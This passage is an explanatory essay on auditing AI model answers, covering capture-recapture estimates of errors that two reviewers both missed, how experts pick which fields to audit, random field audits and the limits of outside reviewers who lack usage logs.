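Real outcomes can sometimes settle whether an answer was right. Attenberg and colleagues contrast hate speech with credit card fraud, which usually comes to light when the customer sees the bill. Medical errors are often less clear. Suppose 2% of patients on the right dose of a drug have a bad reaction, and 5% on the wrong dose do. Then 95% of patients on the wrong dose will seem fine. A developer that could follow 400 patients on each dose would expect 8 reactions on the right dose and 20 on the wrong one, which is fairly good evidence of a difference. With 40 patients on each, it would expect about one and two, which is too few to show a difference reliably.

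### Estimating what both reviewers missed

If two reviewers read the same answers, the overlap between their findings can indicate how many errors both missed. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, or 30%. If the second reviewer also found 30% of all errors, there must be 100:

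**total errors ≈ 40 × 30 / 12 = 100**

Together the reviewers found 58 different errors (40 + 30 − 12) out of an estimated 100, so about 42 remain. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 errors that both found. The usual formula for its uncertainty gives a plausible range of about 65 to 130 errors in total.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. In practice, some errors are obvious to both reviewers and others are hard for both to find, which makes the estimate too low. The table shows three invented situations that would all produce the same counts.

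| Situation | True number of errors | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumption holds | 100 | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| There are 100 more errors that neither can recognise | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| There are 10 obvious errors and 300 subtle ones | 310 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

In the last row, both reviewers find all ten obvious errors. The first also finds 30 of the subtle errors and the second finds 20, but they have only two of these in common.

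The estimate can also be too high. If a heart specialist and a kidney specialist each look mainly for errors in their own field, they will find few of the same errors. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two reviewers seldom reject the same right answer by mistake. If 8 of the first reviewer's 40 errors and 6 of the second's 30 were false alarms, the corrected estimate would be 32 × 24 / 12, or 64.

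A developer could use user complaints as the second list. But users and reviewers both tend to notice obvious errors, so the estimated total number of errors would probably be too low. If the estimate is still well above the number already found, the developer should keep looking.

### Choosing what experts review

Expert audits are especially useful for finding errors that users approved. In the earlier example of 1,000 rated answers, the 895 answers with a thumbs-up included 40 errors. A random sample of 200 of those answers, checked by specialists, would include about nine of the errors, none of which would have appeared in a complaint. But every field needs its own specialists, and somebody has to decide which fields get them.

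Convenience often influences the choice of tasks. Chandra and colleagues say their selection of problems partly reflects whom the organisers knew, and that some areas of physics are better suited to hard problems with checkable answers. In an earlier trial at Epoch AI, a researcher deliberately favoured tasks from their own job.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology, finance and law. They deliberately left out government and real estate to focus on the fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact. This is reasonable for tracking progress, but a developer that audited only those fields could miss bad advice about evictions or disability benefits. The choice of fields may also affect how models rank. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx but did badly at software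 engineering, so it might have ranked lower if the benchmark had included more programming tasks.

A developer can find problems it wouldn't have thought to look for by choosing some fields to audit at random. Suppose 200 fields have never been audited and the model has a serious problem in 30 of them. If the developer audits five random fields each quarter, and an audit always reveals a serious problem if there is one, it has a 56% chance of finding at least one in the first quarter. After a year, when it has audited 20 different fields, the chance is 97%.

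Audits also take more work to find each error as models improve. If each review takes two hours, specialists find an error every ten hours when 20% of answers are wrong, but every 100 hours when 2% are. The developer may then be tempted to stop auditing, even though a wrong dose is just as dangerous when such errors are rare.

Outside experts also lack the logs, which only the developer has. An independent pharmacist can ask a public model about dialysis and show that its answers are wrong, but can't tell whether users ask ten such questions a month or 10,000. Outsiders may also lack the information to judge a published test. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, it verified one, found three flawed and could not reach a verdict on the other four. Developers can't publish private medical conversations as freely as Chandra and colleagues published their physics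 problems, but they could publish how many questions they receive on each topic, or let outside specialists read a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

Experts can write questions that users no longer ask, such as those about Scottish leases, and check whether the answers have improved. But they have to guess how often people would ask those questions. Their findings lead to corrections only if the company acts on them, and OpenAI overruled the expert testers who had doubts about GPT-4o.

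Some harms can't be found by checking answers one at a time. A student who has a chatbot outline every essay may get 30 good outlines and never learn to write one. A teacher who reviewed any one of those conversations would find nothing wrong with the outline.
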